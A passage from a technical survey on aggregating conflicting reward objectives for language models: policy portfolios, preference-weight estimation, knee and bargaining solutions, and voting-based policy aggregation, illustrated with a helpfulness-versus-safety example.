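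Finally, PALM removes redundant policies. It repeatedly keeps the policy that covers the most uncovered grid points, until all are covered. With a 90% requirement, it keeps A, C and D. With a 75% requirement, it can drop C, the only balanced policy, because A and D each score 0.5 at equal weights, which is 77% of C's 0.65.

### The guarantee and the size bound

A policy trained for one weighting also serves nearby ones. If the weights change from w to v, a policy's score changes by

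Σ (vᵢ − wᵢ) · Vᵢ

since the KL penalty is the same under both. Suppose this change is at most ξ for every policy. The policy trained for w then loses at most ξ when the weights become v. The best policy for v can't beat it under w, and gains at most ξ from the change. The policy trained for w is therefore within 2ξ of the best score at v.

For example, if we keep C when the helpfulness weight rises from 0.6 to 0.7, the weighted sum is 0.07 lower than with A, the best policy at 0.7. This is well within the limit of 0.2, but A is far less safe than C. The guarantee covers only the weighted sum, and policies with similar sums can behave very differently.

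If training finds the best policy for each weighting, PALM guarantees that for every weight vector, some policy in the portfolio scores at least

(1 − 2μ) · best score − (3nα · R + 2μ · F)

where n is the number of rewards, R is the largest total of the average rewards (in absolute value) that any policy achieves, and F is the largest penalty. The portfolio contains at most

n · (2 + (6/μ) · ln(1/α))ⁿ⁻¹

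policies. With μ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, this is 556 for two rewards and about 232,000 for three. The largest portfolios in the experiments had three or four policies for two rewards and six for three.

The comparison makes the method look better than it is, because the experiments used much coarser grids. At the settings that produced the largest portfolio in each task, the guaranteed score is below zero, so the theorem's guarantee is not useful. The evidence that these portfolios cover the weightings comes from the measured gaps.

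### Experiments with PALM

*Many Preferences, Few Policies* tested PALM on four tasks. For mathematics problems, it fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on brevity and helpfulness. For HelpSteer, a set of general assistant prompts, it trained small add-on matrices for the same model on coherence, safety, code readability and a general quality score. The other two tasks used multi-objective decoding, which mixes the outputs of existing experts. One combined helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other added humour to those two.

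The baselines had the same number of policies and used evenly spaced or random weights. The gap is a portfolio's largest shortfall across 20 to 200 test weightings, measured at each weighting as a share of the score of a policy produced specifically for that weighting.

| Task | Rewards | Grid points | Policies tried | Policies kept | Gap, PALM | Gap, even weights | Gap, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
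| Mathematics | 2 | 13 | 6–13 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.5% | 6.4% |
| Safety | 2 | 25 | 8 | 4 | 0.04% | 1.0% | 53.2% |
| Assistant with humour | 3 | 61 | 14 | 6 | below 0.01% | 1.0% | 26.3% |
| HelpSteer | 4 | 14,911 | 11–12 | 5 | 6.8% | 14.6% | 41.3% |

Random weights did badly because they often missed the extremes. Evenly spaced weights are a stronger baseline with two rewards than with three or more. With three rewards and five policies, for instance, the study drew five points at random from an evenly spaced grid of six, and the gap rose to 13.7%.

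PALM also tried more policies than the baselines, which produced only the ones they kept. In a fairer comparison, evenly spaced grids were given the same search and pruning. Their gap on HelpSteer fell from 14.6% to 9.8%, so more than half of PALM's advantage there came from the search and pruning, and the rest from its grid. On the safety task, the two grids did equally well with three or four policies. With two, the evenly spaced grid lost up to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.05 for PALM's grid. But taking the policies for the two extreme weightings, without any search, worked as well as PALM in that case, with a gap of 5.3% compared with PALM's 5.4%.

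### More rewards

The grid grows quickly with the number of rewards. At the HelpSteer settings, it has 14,911 points for four rewards, about 289,000 for five and more than 500 billion for ten. PALM trains policies for only a few of these points, but it has to check every one.

As a remedy, the study assumes that each person cares about only a few rewards and builds grids just for those combinations. With 19 rewards there are 171 pairs, which is manageable. Rewards can also overlap. The four HelpSteer rewards came from a reward model with 19 scores, and the study chose them for their low correlation with one another. When it tested portfolios of three policies on weightings of all 19, the gap rose from 14.2% to 16.7%. The increase is modest, but half of the 100 test weightings put no weight outside the original four rewards.

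No portfolio covers a quality that the rewards don't measure. If none of the 19 scores measures humour, a user who wants jokes may find none of the policies funny.

### Portfolios over welfare functions

When the rewards belong to different groups, choosing the welfare function may be the hard part. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) builds portfolios of policies for the p-means, a family of welfare functions in which a lower exponent p gives more priority to worse-off groups. For every p from minus infinity (which counts only the worst-off group) to 1 (the ordinary average), some policy in the portfolio achieves at least a chosen share α of the best possible welfare.

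For N groups, the method starts at

p₀ = −ln N / ln(1/α)

At p₀, the p-mean is at most 1/α times the lowest reward, so the best policy for p₀ also achieves at least α times the best possible p-mean for every lower p. With four groups and α = 0.9, p₀ is about −13.

The method then finds the next exponent that requires a new policy. For fixed rewards, the p-mean never falls as p rises. Suppose the current policy's welfare at exponent a is at least 90% of the best possible welfare at a higher exponent b. At any exponent between them, the policy's welfare is at least its value at a, and the best possible welfare is at most its value at b. The policy therefore achieves at least 90% of the best possible welfare throughout the interval. The method finds such intervals by repeated halving, adds a policy at the end of the covered range, and continues until it reaches p = 1.

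The number of policies is at most proportional to ln κ / ln(1/α), where κ is the ratio of the highest possible reward to the lowest. With κ = 10 and α = 0.9, this expression is about 22, regardless of the number of groups. The portfolio stays small because only p varies. In the drain-cleaner example, C alone achieves at least 94% of the best welfare for every p up to 1, although it loses up to 40% when the weights can vary. Because p-means give all groups the same weight, the portfolio doesn't help people who disagree about whether a large group should count for more.

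Kim and colleagues tested the method on a simulated taxi serving four routes, on aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods after a disaster, and on data from ARMMAN, an Indian organization that runs health programmes for mothers and children. They also tried a version that needs less computation. It solves one optimization problem per policy and always splits the interval that appears to be covered worst. The table shows the lowest share of the best welfare over a grid of exponents, with the number of optimization problems in brackets.

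| Experiment | Policies | Full method | Cheaper version | Random exponents | Random policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 97% (44) | 92% (3) | 65% | 54% |
| Disaster aid | 4 | 99.8% (43) | 92.1% (4) | 88.8% | 60.9% |
| Health calls | 5 | 99.4% (30) | 98.2% (5) | 95.7% | 63.5% |

In the taxi problem, coverage fell to 87% when the portfolio grew to eight policies, probably because the learning algorithm didn't find the exact optimum for each exponent. All three experiments "solved" each problem by searching a fixed collection of trained policies, so they didn't test how much computation it would take to train new ones.

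### Inspection and presets

If the set is small enough, the simplest approach is to show people every policy's average rewards, as Hayes and colleagues suggest. Developers can also read the policies' responses. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* gives an example from the safety task, where a prompt asks whether it is wrong to kill rabbits for fun. The policy with equal weights and one of the two extreme policies gave almost the same answer, that it wasn't wrong. The policy PALM chose instead, with weights of about 0.70 and 0.30, answered that people generally consider it wrong. One prompt proves little about coverage, but a reviewer would learn something from the responses that average rewards don't show.

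A provider can also offer the portfolio as a menu of presets. *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake, 2026) presents a method for helping users who can't say what they want from a model. In each round, the user compares responses from two models and can add a remark, such as a wish for something cheap. The method updates its estimates of how much the user would like each model, then tries models whose estimates are high or still uncertain. It stops when the user's budget of money or rounds runs out. The method doesn't need reward models, so it can respond to qualities they miss, provided some model in the pool has those qualities.

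### Estimating a person's weights

Comparisons can also reveal the weights. Two questions are enough to choose among A, C and D for someone who always prefers the policy with the higher weighted sum. If they prefer C to D, their weight on helpfulness is above 1/3, and if they prefer C to A, it is below 7/11. Real answers are noisy, so methods fit a statistical model to them.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, give a complete procedure. It represents a person by a list of weights λ, which can have any size or sign. For each comparison t, let xₜ be the reward vector of the response the person preferred minus that of the other. The estimate is the λ that minimizes

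Σ log(1 + exp(−λ · xₜ)) + (c/2) · |λ|²

The first term is the Bradley–Terry loss. The second keeps the weights small while there are few answers.

Suppose c = 0.1 and the person prefers C to A, so x₁ = (−0.4, 0.7). The estimate is (−0.83, 1.45), as if the person disliked helpfulness. If they then prefer C to D, x₂ is (0.6, −0.3) and the estimate becomes (1.10, 1.34). Helpfulness now has 45% of the total weight, and C is the best policy for that weighting.

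To choose the next question, the procedure computes

H = Σ pₜ(1 − pₜ) · xₜxₜᵀ + c · I

where pₜ is the predicted probability of answer t and I is the identity matrix. H records how much the answers have revealed about each combination of weights. The next pair of responses is one whose difference x makes xᵀH⁻¹x as large as possible, so that the answer is informative where earlier ones were not. In the example, x points almost equally toward more helpfulness and more safety. The answer would show how sharply the person distinguishes between responses, but little about the balance between the rewards. For choosing from a portfolio, where only the balance matters, another question about A and C might be more useful.

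In tests with simulated users, 15 questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. The trained system's responses beat the original model's 77% of the time after 5 answers, 83% after 10 and 85% after 20. Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, learned each person's weights from 15 comparisons and tested them on 15 more. The volunteers preferred the personalized response to GPT-4o's default 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The researchers didn't compare the personalized responses with ones tailored to someone else, so part of the gain could come from changes that most people like.

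The procedure needs few answers from a new user because it learns its reward functions beforehand from many people's judgments of the same pairs. Such data are scarce, and Shenfeld and colleagues relied largely on language models to simulate human raters.

Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, use predefined rewards instead. They start with a probability distribution over the weights whose average is equal weights, update it after the comparisons, and use the new average to merge the parameters of 16 to 29 experts. With 100 comparisons per simulated user, the merged models beat an equal merge in 64% to 92% of decided comparisons, depending on the task, and some gain appeared after 10. But on all three tasks, the simulated users preferred the outputs from a plain maximum-likelihood estimate. In separate simulations, the ranges of plausible weights were about as wide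 after 10 or 25 comparisons as before any, so a few answers can improve the output while leaving most of the weights unknown.

Comparing single responses can also hide what a policy does. Someone who sees one response from an equal mixture of A and D judges only a full answer or only a refusal. Shao and colleagues therefore ask people to compare whole policies, each described by a few possible outcomes and their probabilities. For example, one route to the airport might take 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise, while the subway always takes an hour. They prove that the number of questions needed grows only slightly faster than the number of rewards, assuming people answer correctly whenever the difference is large enough to notice.

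### Where people can have different policies

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for serving people separately and lists ways to do it without a full model for each person, such as small add-on matrices. But the benefit of a fixed preset may be modest. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) fitted a model of users' tastes to about 115,000 votes from Arena, a site where people compare anonymous responses. They predicted that, compared with always getting the best single model of ten, users would prefer having their own fixed model 55% of the time. The figure rose to 65% when the choice was made among all ten models' finished responses, using both the user's tastes and the prompt.

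Much of what people want therefore depends on the prompt, and a preset doesn't adjust to the prompt. When its instructions described the user's tastes, the best model had a 68% win rate on a subset of prompts, about as good as choosing among ten models. But the ten models were general-purpose products, and a portfolio designed to cover different tastes could do better.

Giving people separate policies avoids a collective choice only when each person's policy affects no one else. Response length and tone mostly meet this condition. ARMMAN's health workers can't follow three policies at once, because time spent calling one mother is time not spent calling another. The staff can use the portfolio to compare what each policy would do for different age and education groups, but they still have to pick one policy for everyone.

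Letting each user choose from a menu can raise the same problem. Someone who selects A may use the full drain-cleaner answer to hurt another person, who had no say in the selection. If the developer removes A from the menu, users who care only about helpfulness lose 0.4. In deciding whether that loss is acceptable, the developer is again choosing for everyone.

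## Choosing one point: knees, distances and bargaining solutions

When one policy has to serve everyone and nobody can state the weights, a developer can use a formula to choose the policy. Some formulas use the shape of the frontier to identify a balanced point. Others come from bargaining theory, which studies what compromise parties with conflicting interests should accept. Zheng and Wang (2021), in *Multi-Objective Recommendations*, describe the shape-based formulas as guesses at what an absent decision maker would have preferred.

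### Knee points

A *knee* is a point on the frontier where a small gain on either reward means a large loss on the other. In the drain-cleaner example, C is a knee. Mixing in some A to gain 0.1 in helpfulness lowers safety by 0.175, and mixing in some D to gain 0.1 in safety lowers helpfulness by 0.2.

The method in *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) rescales each reward to run from 0 to 1 along the frontier. It then draws a straight line between the two extreme policies and picks the policy farthest from it. With A and D as the extremes, a policy with helpfulness h and safety s lies at a distance of

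(h + s − 1) / √2

This is 0.21 for C and 0.07 for B. The formula ranks policies exactly as an equally weighted sum of the rescaled rewards does, so the method still uses weights. It takes them from the ranges of the rewards, which depend on the extremes. If the model could also give a reckless answer that scores 1.05 for helpfulness and −2 for safety, the safety range would triple, the other answers' rescaled safety scores would move closer together, and the knee would move from C to A.

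Another method picks the policy where the frontier bends most sharply. *Post-hoc Selection of Pareto-Optimal Solutions in Search and Recommendation* (Paparella, Anelli and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that compares the directions from each policy to its two neighbours, using a vertical or horizontal line where an end point has no neighbour. The frontier turns by 34° at C, 30° at A and 27° at D, so C is the knee. If all safety scores triple, the turns become 23° at C, 11° at A and 56° at D, so the refusal D is the knee. The paper lists this method among those that don't need rescaled rewards, but its result depends on the scale.

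It also depends on which policies the developer has trained. A KL penalty rounds off the corner at C and spreads the turn over several policies. For the five policies trained earlier at β = 0.1, the turn is 15° at equal weights but 33° at helpfulness alone. The method therefore picks the policy trained only for helpfulness, which has an average safety of 0.05.

Developers can also draw many random weightings and pick the policy that wins most often. In the example, A wins for 36% of weightings, D for 33% and C for 30%. With 100 draws, A leads D by 3 wins on average, but the standard deviation of that lead is about 8, so the result is largely due to chance.

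Binois, Habbal and Picheny (2021), in *A game theoretic perspective on Bayesian multi-objective optimization*, warn that whether a knee exists and where it lies vary, especially with many objectives. Work on language models uses the term informally. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) tried three values of a training parameter, so only the middle one wasn't an extreme. It called that value the knee because it halved toxicity from about 0.24 to 0.12 with a modest loss of fluency.

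### Distance to the ideal and hypervolume

The *ideal point* combines the best value of each reward that any policy achieves, here (1, 1). C is at distance 0.5 from it, B is at 0.73, and A and D are both at 1. No mixture is closer than C. If we triple every safety score, including the ideal point's, the closest policy becomes a nearly even mixture of C and D, at (0.31, 0.85) in the original units.

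Rescaling both rewards to a common range removes this effect, but the developer still has to choose a measure of distance, which amounts to choosing a welfare function. Adding the two shortfalls gives the same ranking as an equally weighted sum. Counting only the larger shortfall selects (0.636, 0.636), the same mixture of C and A as the worst-off rule. Straight-line distance lies between these two.

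Hypervolume, the area of reward space that policies dominate, can also rank single policies. Paparella and colleagues use the area of each policy's own rectangle. From a reference point of (0, 0), this is 0.42 for C and 0.24 for B, the same as the product of the two rewards. A different rule picks the policy whose removal would reduce the total area most. That is again C, with a loss of 0.24, but this rule is less stable:

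- With the reference point at (−1, −1), removing D costs 0.30 and removing C still costs 0.24, so the rule picks the refusal.
- Suppose the developer adds a policy that answers C 98% of the time and D otherwise. From (0, 0), C and its near-copy then contribute less than 0.01 each, and the rule picks B, which a mixture of A and C dominates.

Paparella and colleagues compared several rules on trained models that rank search results, trading ranking quality against speed. Among the tree-based models, the distance rule chose the one with the highest quality score, 0.523. The rectangle rule chose one that scored 0.518 and was eight times as fast. The distance was measured from an ideal of perfect quality and zero time, and since every model needed only millionths of a second per document, speed had almost no effect on it. Moving the rectangle rule's reference point farther away made that rule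 choose an extreme model too.

### What a fair bargain should satisfy

Geometric rules treat the frontier as a shape and leave out what each party could have without the others. Bargaining theory adds this as a *disagreement point* d, the reward vector that the parties get if they reach no compromise. The parties may be rater groups or, by analogy, objectives. John Nash posed the problem in 1950: given a convex set of achievable outcomes and a disagreement point, which outcome should the parties choose? He and later economists proposed conditions, or axioms, for the answer:

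- *Pareto optimality*: no other policy dominates the chosen one.
- *Symmetry*: if the parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
- *Scale invariance*: changing the units or the zero of one party's reward, for the policies and the disagreement point alike, doesn't change the choice.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: removing policies that the parties didn't choose doesn't change the choice.
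- *Individual monotonicity*: if new policies become available and one party's highest possible reward stays the same, the other party doesn't lose.

No rule satisfies all five, because Nash proved that the first four allow only one rule, and that rule violates the fifth.

### The Nash solution

The Nash solution maximizes the product of the gains,

(V₁ − d₁) · (V₂ − d₂)

among policies that leave neither party below the disagreement point. With the vague answer E as the disagreement point, C gains 0.2 in helpfulness and 0.3 in safety. The product is 0.06, and no other policy has a higher one.

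The same example shows why the four axioms lead to this rule. Dividing all helpfulness gains by 0.2 and all safety gains by 0.3 makes C's gains (1, 1). No achievable policy has rescaled gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, mixing a little of it into C would raise the product, which C already maximizes. The achievable gains therefore lie within a larger set that contains every pair adding up to at most 2. Swapping the two parties leaves this set unchanged, so symmetry and Pareto optimality require choosing (1, 1) from it. C is still available when the set is reduced to the achievable policies, so independence of irrelevant alternatives requires choosing C there too. By scale invariance, C is also the choice in the original units.

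The Nash solution breaks monotonicity in the following example. The disagreement point is (0, 0), and a model's best compromise scores (0.75, 0.75), alongside A and D. The Nash solution picks that compromise. An improved model then learns an answer that scores (1, 0.7). By mixing this answer with D, it can be safer than the old model at any level of helpfulness. Yet the Nash solution picks the new answer, which lowers safety from 0.75 to 0.70. A developer might welcome this trade between two objectives, but if the rewards belonged to two groups, one of them could fairly complain that a better model had made it worse off.

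### The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution

In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. Let bᵢ be the highest reward party i can get without pushing the other below the disagreement point. Their solution gives each party the same share of its largest possible gain:

(V₁ − d₁) / (b₁ − d₁) = (V₂ − d₂) / (b₂ − d₂)

*The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution for many-objective Bayesian optimization* (Binois, Picheny and colleagues, 2019) describes this solution as the point where the frontier crosses the line from d to b.

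With E as the disagreement point, neither score may fall below 0.4. Helpfulness can then reach at most 0.771 and safety at most 0.8, so their largest possible gains over E are 0.371 and 0.4. A mixture of 92.5% C and 7.5% A, at (0.630, 0.648), gives each objective 61.9% of its largest gain.

The derivation again starts by rescaling so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and each party's largest gain is 1. Let (t, t) be the point where the frontier crosses the diagonal. The points (t, t), (1, 0) and (0, 1), together with everything they dominate or can produce by mixing, form a smaller symmetric set, so the choice there is (t, t). The full set has the same largest gains, so by monotonicity each party gets at least t. Since (t, t) is on the frontier, neither can get more than t unless the other gets less, so the choice from the full set is also (t, t).

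The drawback is that options nobody picks can affect the result. With (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the solution is (0.636, 0.636), a mixture of C and A. If the developer removes the refusal D, which is not part of that mixture, the maximum safety falls from 1 to 0.7 and the solution moves to (0.714, 0.500). The Nash solution stays at C.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is scale invariant, because a change of units multiplies a party's gain and its largest possible gain by the same factor. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, mistakenly lists it as not scale invariant. Binois and colleagues show that the solution does change under nonlinear rescaling, such as taking the logarithm of one reward. They propose replacing each score with its rank among sampled alternatives. Ranks stay the same under any rescaling that preserves order, but the result then depends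 on how the developer samples the alternatives.

### The egalitarian solution

The egalitarian solution gives every party the same gain, V₁ − d₁ = V₂ − d₂. With E as the disagreement point, the solution is (0.636, 0.636). It satisfies a stronger form of monotonicity, under which adding options never makes any party worse off, even if the new options change the largest possible gains.

The egalitarian solution is not scale-invariant. Tripling the safety scores makes each unit represent a third as much safety as before and moves the solution to (0.712, 0.504). The egalitarian solution is therefore a poor fit for separately learned rewards, whose units are arbitrary. It suits cases where a unit, such as a minute saved, means the same for every party.

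### What counts as disagreement for a trained model

In bargaining between companies, the disagreement point is what each company would get without a deal. A helpfulness reward has no such fallback, so the developer has to choose one. Garrido-Merchán notes that designers usually leave this choice implicit. The table shows how much it affects the result.

| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky | Egalitarian |
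|---|---|---|---|
| Zero on both rewards, (0, 0) | (0.600, 0.700) | (0.636, 0.636) | (0.636, 0.636) |
| Vague answer E, (0.4, 0.4) | (0.600, 0.700) | (0.630, 0.648) | (0.636, 0.636) |
| Reference policy giving all five responses equally, (0.56, 0.48) | (0.643, 0.625) | (0.651, 0.611) | (0.665, 0.585) |
| Cautious reference policy, (0.16, 0.76) | (0.320, 0.840) | (0.320, 0.840) | (0.267, 0.867) |
| Refusal D, (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |

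The reference policy is a natural starting point for bargaining because it is the model people would have without this stage of training. Each rule then guarantees that training makes no party worse off. But the result also reflects how the reference policy balances the rewards. The cautious model in the fourth row refuses 60% of the time, and bargaining from it gives about half the helpfulness of bargaining from the uniform one.

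The refusal, D, isn't a neutral fallback when one of the parties is safety. It already has the highest possible safety, so every other policy makes that party worse off, and all three rules return the refusal. A refusal makes more sense as a fallback between rater groups. Suppose a majority gives B, C and D rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and a minority gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. The minority prefers a refusal to B, so it wouldn't agree to B. The Nash solution is C regardless of the majority's size, and both groups gain 0.5 over the refusal.

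Binois and colleagues mention two further options. One is the *nadir*, which combines the worst value of each reward along the frontier. It is (0, 0) in the example and, like the knee, shifts when someone adds a more extreme policy. The other is the minimum each party says in advance it will accept. Bargaining then divides what remains after everyone has received their minimum.

Parties who state their own fallback have a reason to exaggerate it. If the safety side claims a fallback of 0.6 instead of 0.4, the egalitarian solution moves from (0.636, 0.636) to (0.533, 0.733). The Nash solution stays at C only because C is a corner of the frontier.

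A Nash objective written without a disagreement point still has one implicitly. In their multi-party method, Zhong and colleagues add a constant c to every learned reward to make all average rewards positive, as their Nash objective requires. They acknowledge that different values of c may lead to different policies. Adding c is equivalent to setting the disagreement point at −c for every party. When c is very large, the Nash product ranks policies almost the same way as the plain sum of rewards.

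### Bargaining with trained models

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) applied the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution to models that predict income for two groups of workers. The disagreement point was a baseline prediction, such as the average income, and each group's ideal was the best model for that group alone. In North Dakota, age was about ten times as useful for predicting the incomes of non-white workers as those of white workers. A rule that minimizes the larger of the two groups' absolute shortfalls from their own best models was also tested there. It captured 82% of the possible improvement for non-white workers but −74% for white workers, whose predictions became worse than the baseline. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gave both groups 57% of their possible improvement.

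Such imbalances were common. In 73% of 400 combinations of state, grouping and feature, the possible improvement differed noticeably between the groups. Han and colleagues also cover more than two groups, where no rule can satisfy Pareto optimality, symmetry, scale invariance and the original monotonicity axiom together. Their rule for this case raises the lowest share of possible improvement as far as it can, then the second lowest, and so on. They tested only linear models, and name language model evaluation as a possible application.

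With language models, researchers have used bargaining to combine training updates. Navon and colleagues introduced the approach in 2022, treating each small update as a separate bargain. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes the disagreement point as leaving the parameters unchanged, and the options as all updates up to a fixed size. It also uses the idea to merge experts inside a network. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) applies bargaining on top of GRPO, weighting the gradients so that the update approximately maximizes the product of the rewards' gains.

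For the earlier gradients (3, 0) and (−1, 1), the Nash direction is (0.38, 0.92), which raises helpfulness by 1.15 and safety by 0.54 per unit of step length. With two rewards, GAPO finds the same direction by dividing each gradient by its length. A series of fair updates can still produce an unfair policy, because each update starts from a new disagreement point and an early advantage for one reward becomes part of the baseline for the next bargain. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) avoids this by first letting the objectives compete until they reach an equilibrium, then using that equilibrium as the fixed disagreement point from which all gains are measured.

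None of these studies uses a bargaining solution to pick one finished language model from a frontier. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual practice as computing an approximate frontier and letting practitioners select a trade-off afterwards.

### When the parties hold different beliefs

Bargaining solutions usually assume that the parties agree on each policy's average rewards. But two parties may disagree about what will happen, and so about what a policy is worth to each of them. Critch studied two parties who build a machine together, each with its own beliefs and utility function. He proved that a Pareto-optimal policy must evaluate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs, and must shift priority over time toward the party whose beliefs better predict what the machine observes.

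In his example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. If the robot always splits the cake, each gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it sees red and to Bob when it sees green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, so both prefer this bet to an even split.

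To see why the weights shift, write out the weighted sum of the two parties' expectations. It has one term for each observation o:

w₁ · P₁(o) · U₁ + w₂ · P₂(o) · U₂

where P₁(o) and P₂(o) are the probabilities that the parties gave to o in advance, and U₁ and U₂ are their utilities from what the robot then does. The robot can choose a different action for each observation, so it maximizes each term separately. After seeing red, it acts as if Alice's weight were w₁ · P₁(red) and Bob's were w₂ · P₂(red). Equal starting weights become 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling, and giving Alice the whole cake scores 27 against 20 for a split. With the weights fixed at one half, the split would score 20 and the whole cake 15, so the robot would always split and both would lose the bet they wanted.

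If the parties share the same beliefs, the probabilities are equal and the weights never change, which is the case Harsanyi's weighted sum describes. If their beliefs differ, the shifts multiply. Suppose an event happens 60% of the time, and one party predicts 60% while the other predicts 50%. The better predictor's weight is typically about 7.5 times the other's after 100 observations, and more than 20,000 times after 500.

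The argument for accepting this is that both parties agreed to it knowingly and both expected to gain. For any policy without the shift, there is another that both expect to be better. The main objection is the one Mongin and Pivato raise against combining preferences that rest on conflicting beliefs. Whatever the true probability of red, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and the split produces 40.

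For a public AI system, the result is hard to defend. Forecasting poorly doesn't weaken a rater group's claim to safe and useful answers, and its members never agreed that their influence should depend on their forecasts. The result is easier to defend for two companies or states that negotiate with good advice and could each build their own system. Even then, Critch assumes that each side knows the other's beliefs but keeps its own, although a large disagreement would normally suggest that the other side knows something it doesn't. He also warns that the parties may gain by misreporting their beliefs.

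The result is a theorem that Critch did not test on a trained model. It also doesn't determine the starting weights, which the parties would still have to negotiate with their fallbacks in mind.

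## Voting over policies

Bargaining solutions depend on a disagreement point, which is hard to choose for a trained model. Voting needs only each party's ranking of the options, where a party is a rater group or an objective. A party's average reward ranks every policy, and multiplying the reward by a positive number or adding a constant doesn't change the ranking. In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia therefore treat policies as candidates in an election.

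Most voting rules count candidates. The Borda rule, for example, gives a candidate one point for each candidate that a voter ranks below it. There are infinitely many randomized policies, so Alamdari and colleagues measure the volume of a set of policies instead of counting its members.

### Rank as a share of the policy space

Each policy is a point in the polytope of occupancy measures. For party i, let

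Fᵢ(v) = (volume of the policies with Vᵢ ≤ v) / (volume of all policies)

A policy's rank for party i is Fᵢ(Vᵢ), the share of the policy space that the party likes no more than this policy. This rank is also the probability that the party likes the policy at least as much as one drawn uniformly at random.

Suppose one group of raters cares only about the helpfulness scores in the drain-cleaner example and another only about the safety scores. A random policy assigns probabilities to the five responses, with every combination that adds up to 1 equally likely. The first group prefers always answering C to 59% of these policies, and the second group prefers it to 94%. Tripling the safety scores changes neither percentage.

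Equal gains in helpfulness can change a policy's rank by very different amounts. Raising average helpfulness from 0.6 to 0.7 raises a policy's rank for the first group from 59% to 84%. Raising it from 0.9 to 1 adds only 0.2 percentage points, because few random policies are that helpful.

### The proportional veto core

In Moulin's *proportional veto core* (1981), x% of the voters can veto x% of the candidates. For policies, a coalition with a share s of the parties blocks a policy if all its members prefer to it every policy in a set that makes up more than 1 − s of the volume. The core contains every policy that no coalition blocks. In the example, each group can block any policy it ranks below 50%, and together they can block any policy off the frontier. The core is therefore the part of the frontier from (0.568, 0.716) to (0.728, 0.475), which includes C.

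To find a policy in the core, the n parties take turns removing the policies they like least. Each party removes slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, so some policies always remain. No coalition can block a remaining policy by more than a small margin. A coalition with a fraction s of the parties has removed almost s of the volume, and each policy it removed is one that some member likes less than the remaining policy. The policies that all its members prefer can therefore fill at most slightly more than 1 − s of the volume, which is the threshold for blocking. The algorithm returns the remaining policy with the highest sum of rewards.

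The result depends on which group goes first. If the helpfulness group does, the safety group can then remove nearly all the remaining policies except its favourite among them, and the result is close to (0.568, 0.716). If the safety group goes first, the result is close to (0.728, 0.475).

The core can be large. According to *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020), it contains half of the candidates on average when voters rank a finite list at random. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* that it can also consist of a single option that nobody finds acceptable. Suppose three voters judge four answers. Each voter ranks a different one of the first three answers last, ranks the fourth answer second to last, and approves only the other two. Each of the first three answers then has the approval of two voters. But each voter can veto one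 answer, and together they veto the first three, which leaves only the fourth answer, which nobody approves.

Dong and colleagues' remedy lets a coalition block an option only if all its members disapprove of it, and gives the coalition more power when few people approve of the option. An option that fewer than half of the voters approve of can then never pass, although sometimes no option passes. They tested the rule on 319 sets of four AI-generated answers to ethical prompts. It never passed an answer that fewer than half of the annotators approved of, while a version without the adjustment for approval numbers did so in 52 sets. In 50 sets, simple majority approval passed an answer that a minority should have been able to veto.

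### Quantile fairness

With ten parties, the core guarantees a single party only a rank of about 10%. A policy is *q-quantile fair* if its rank is at least q for every party. Quantile fairness comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), which studies how to divide indivisible items and relies on the Erdős Matching Conjecture for its main guarantee. Alamdari and colleagues prove without the conjecture that some policy always has a rank of at least 1/e, about 36.8%, for every party, however many parties there are. This is twice the guarantee for indivisible items.

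That policy is the polytope's *centroid*, the average of all its points. Rewards are linear, so the policies that a party likes no more than the centroid lie on one side of a flat cut through it. Grünbaum proved in 1960 that this side is smallest, as a share of the volume, when the shape is a cone with its tip on that side. In d dimensions, a cone's centroid lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base. A cut there, parallel to the base, separates a smaller cone with a share of the volume equal to

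(d / (d + 1))ᵈ

This is 1/2 in one dimension and 4/9 in two, and it falls toward 1/e as d grows.

An example with one prompt shows that no higher guarantee is possible. Suppose there are k responses and k parties, and each party gives a different response a reward of 0 and all the others 1. The probabilities add up to 1, so every policy gives some response a probability of at least 1/k. The party that gives this response 0 likes the policy at least as much as another policy only if that other policy gives the response at least the same probability. The policies that give it at least 1/k form a copy of the whole policy space, scaled by 1 − 1/k in each of k − 1 dimensions. They make up (1 − 1/k)ᵏ⁻¹ of the volume, which is 41% for five responses and approaches 1/e as k grows.

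The proof in *Policy Aggregation* gives each party one favourite response instead of one it objects to. That version doesn't establish the limit, because the uniform policy then has a rank of 59% for every party when there are five responses, and a higher percentage when there are more responses. Reversing the rewards, as above, fixes the proof.

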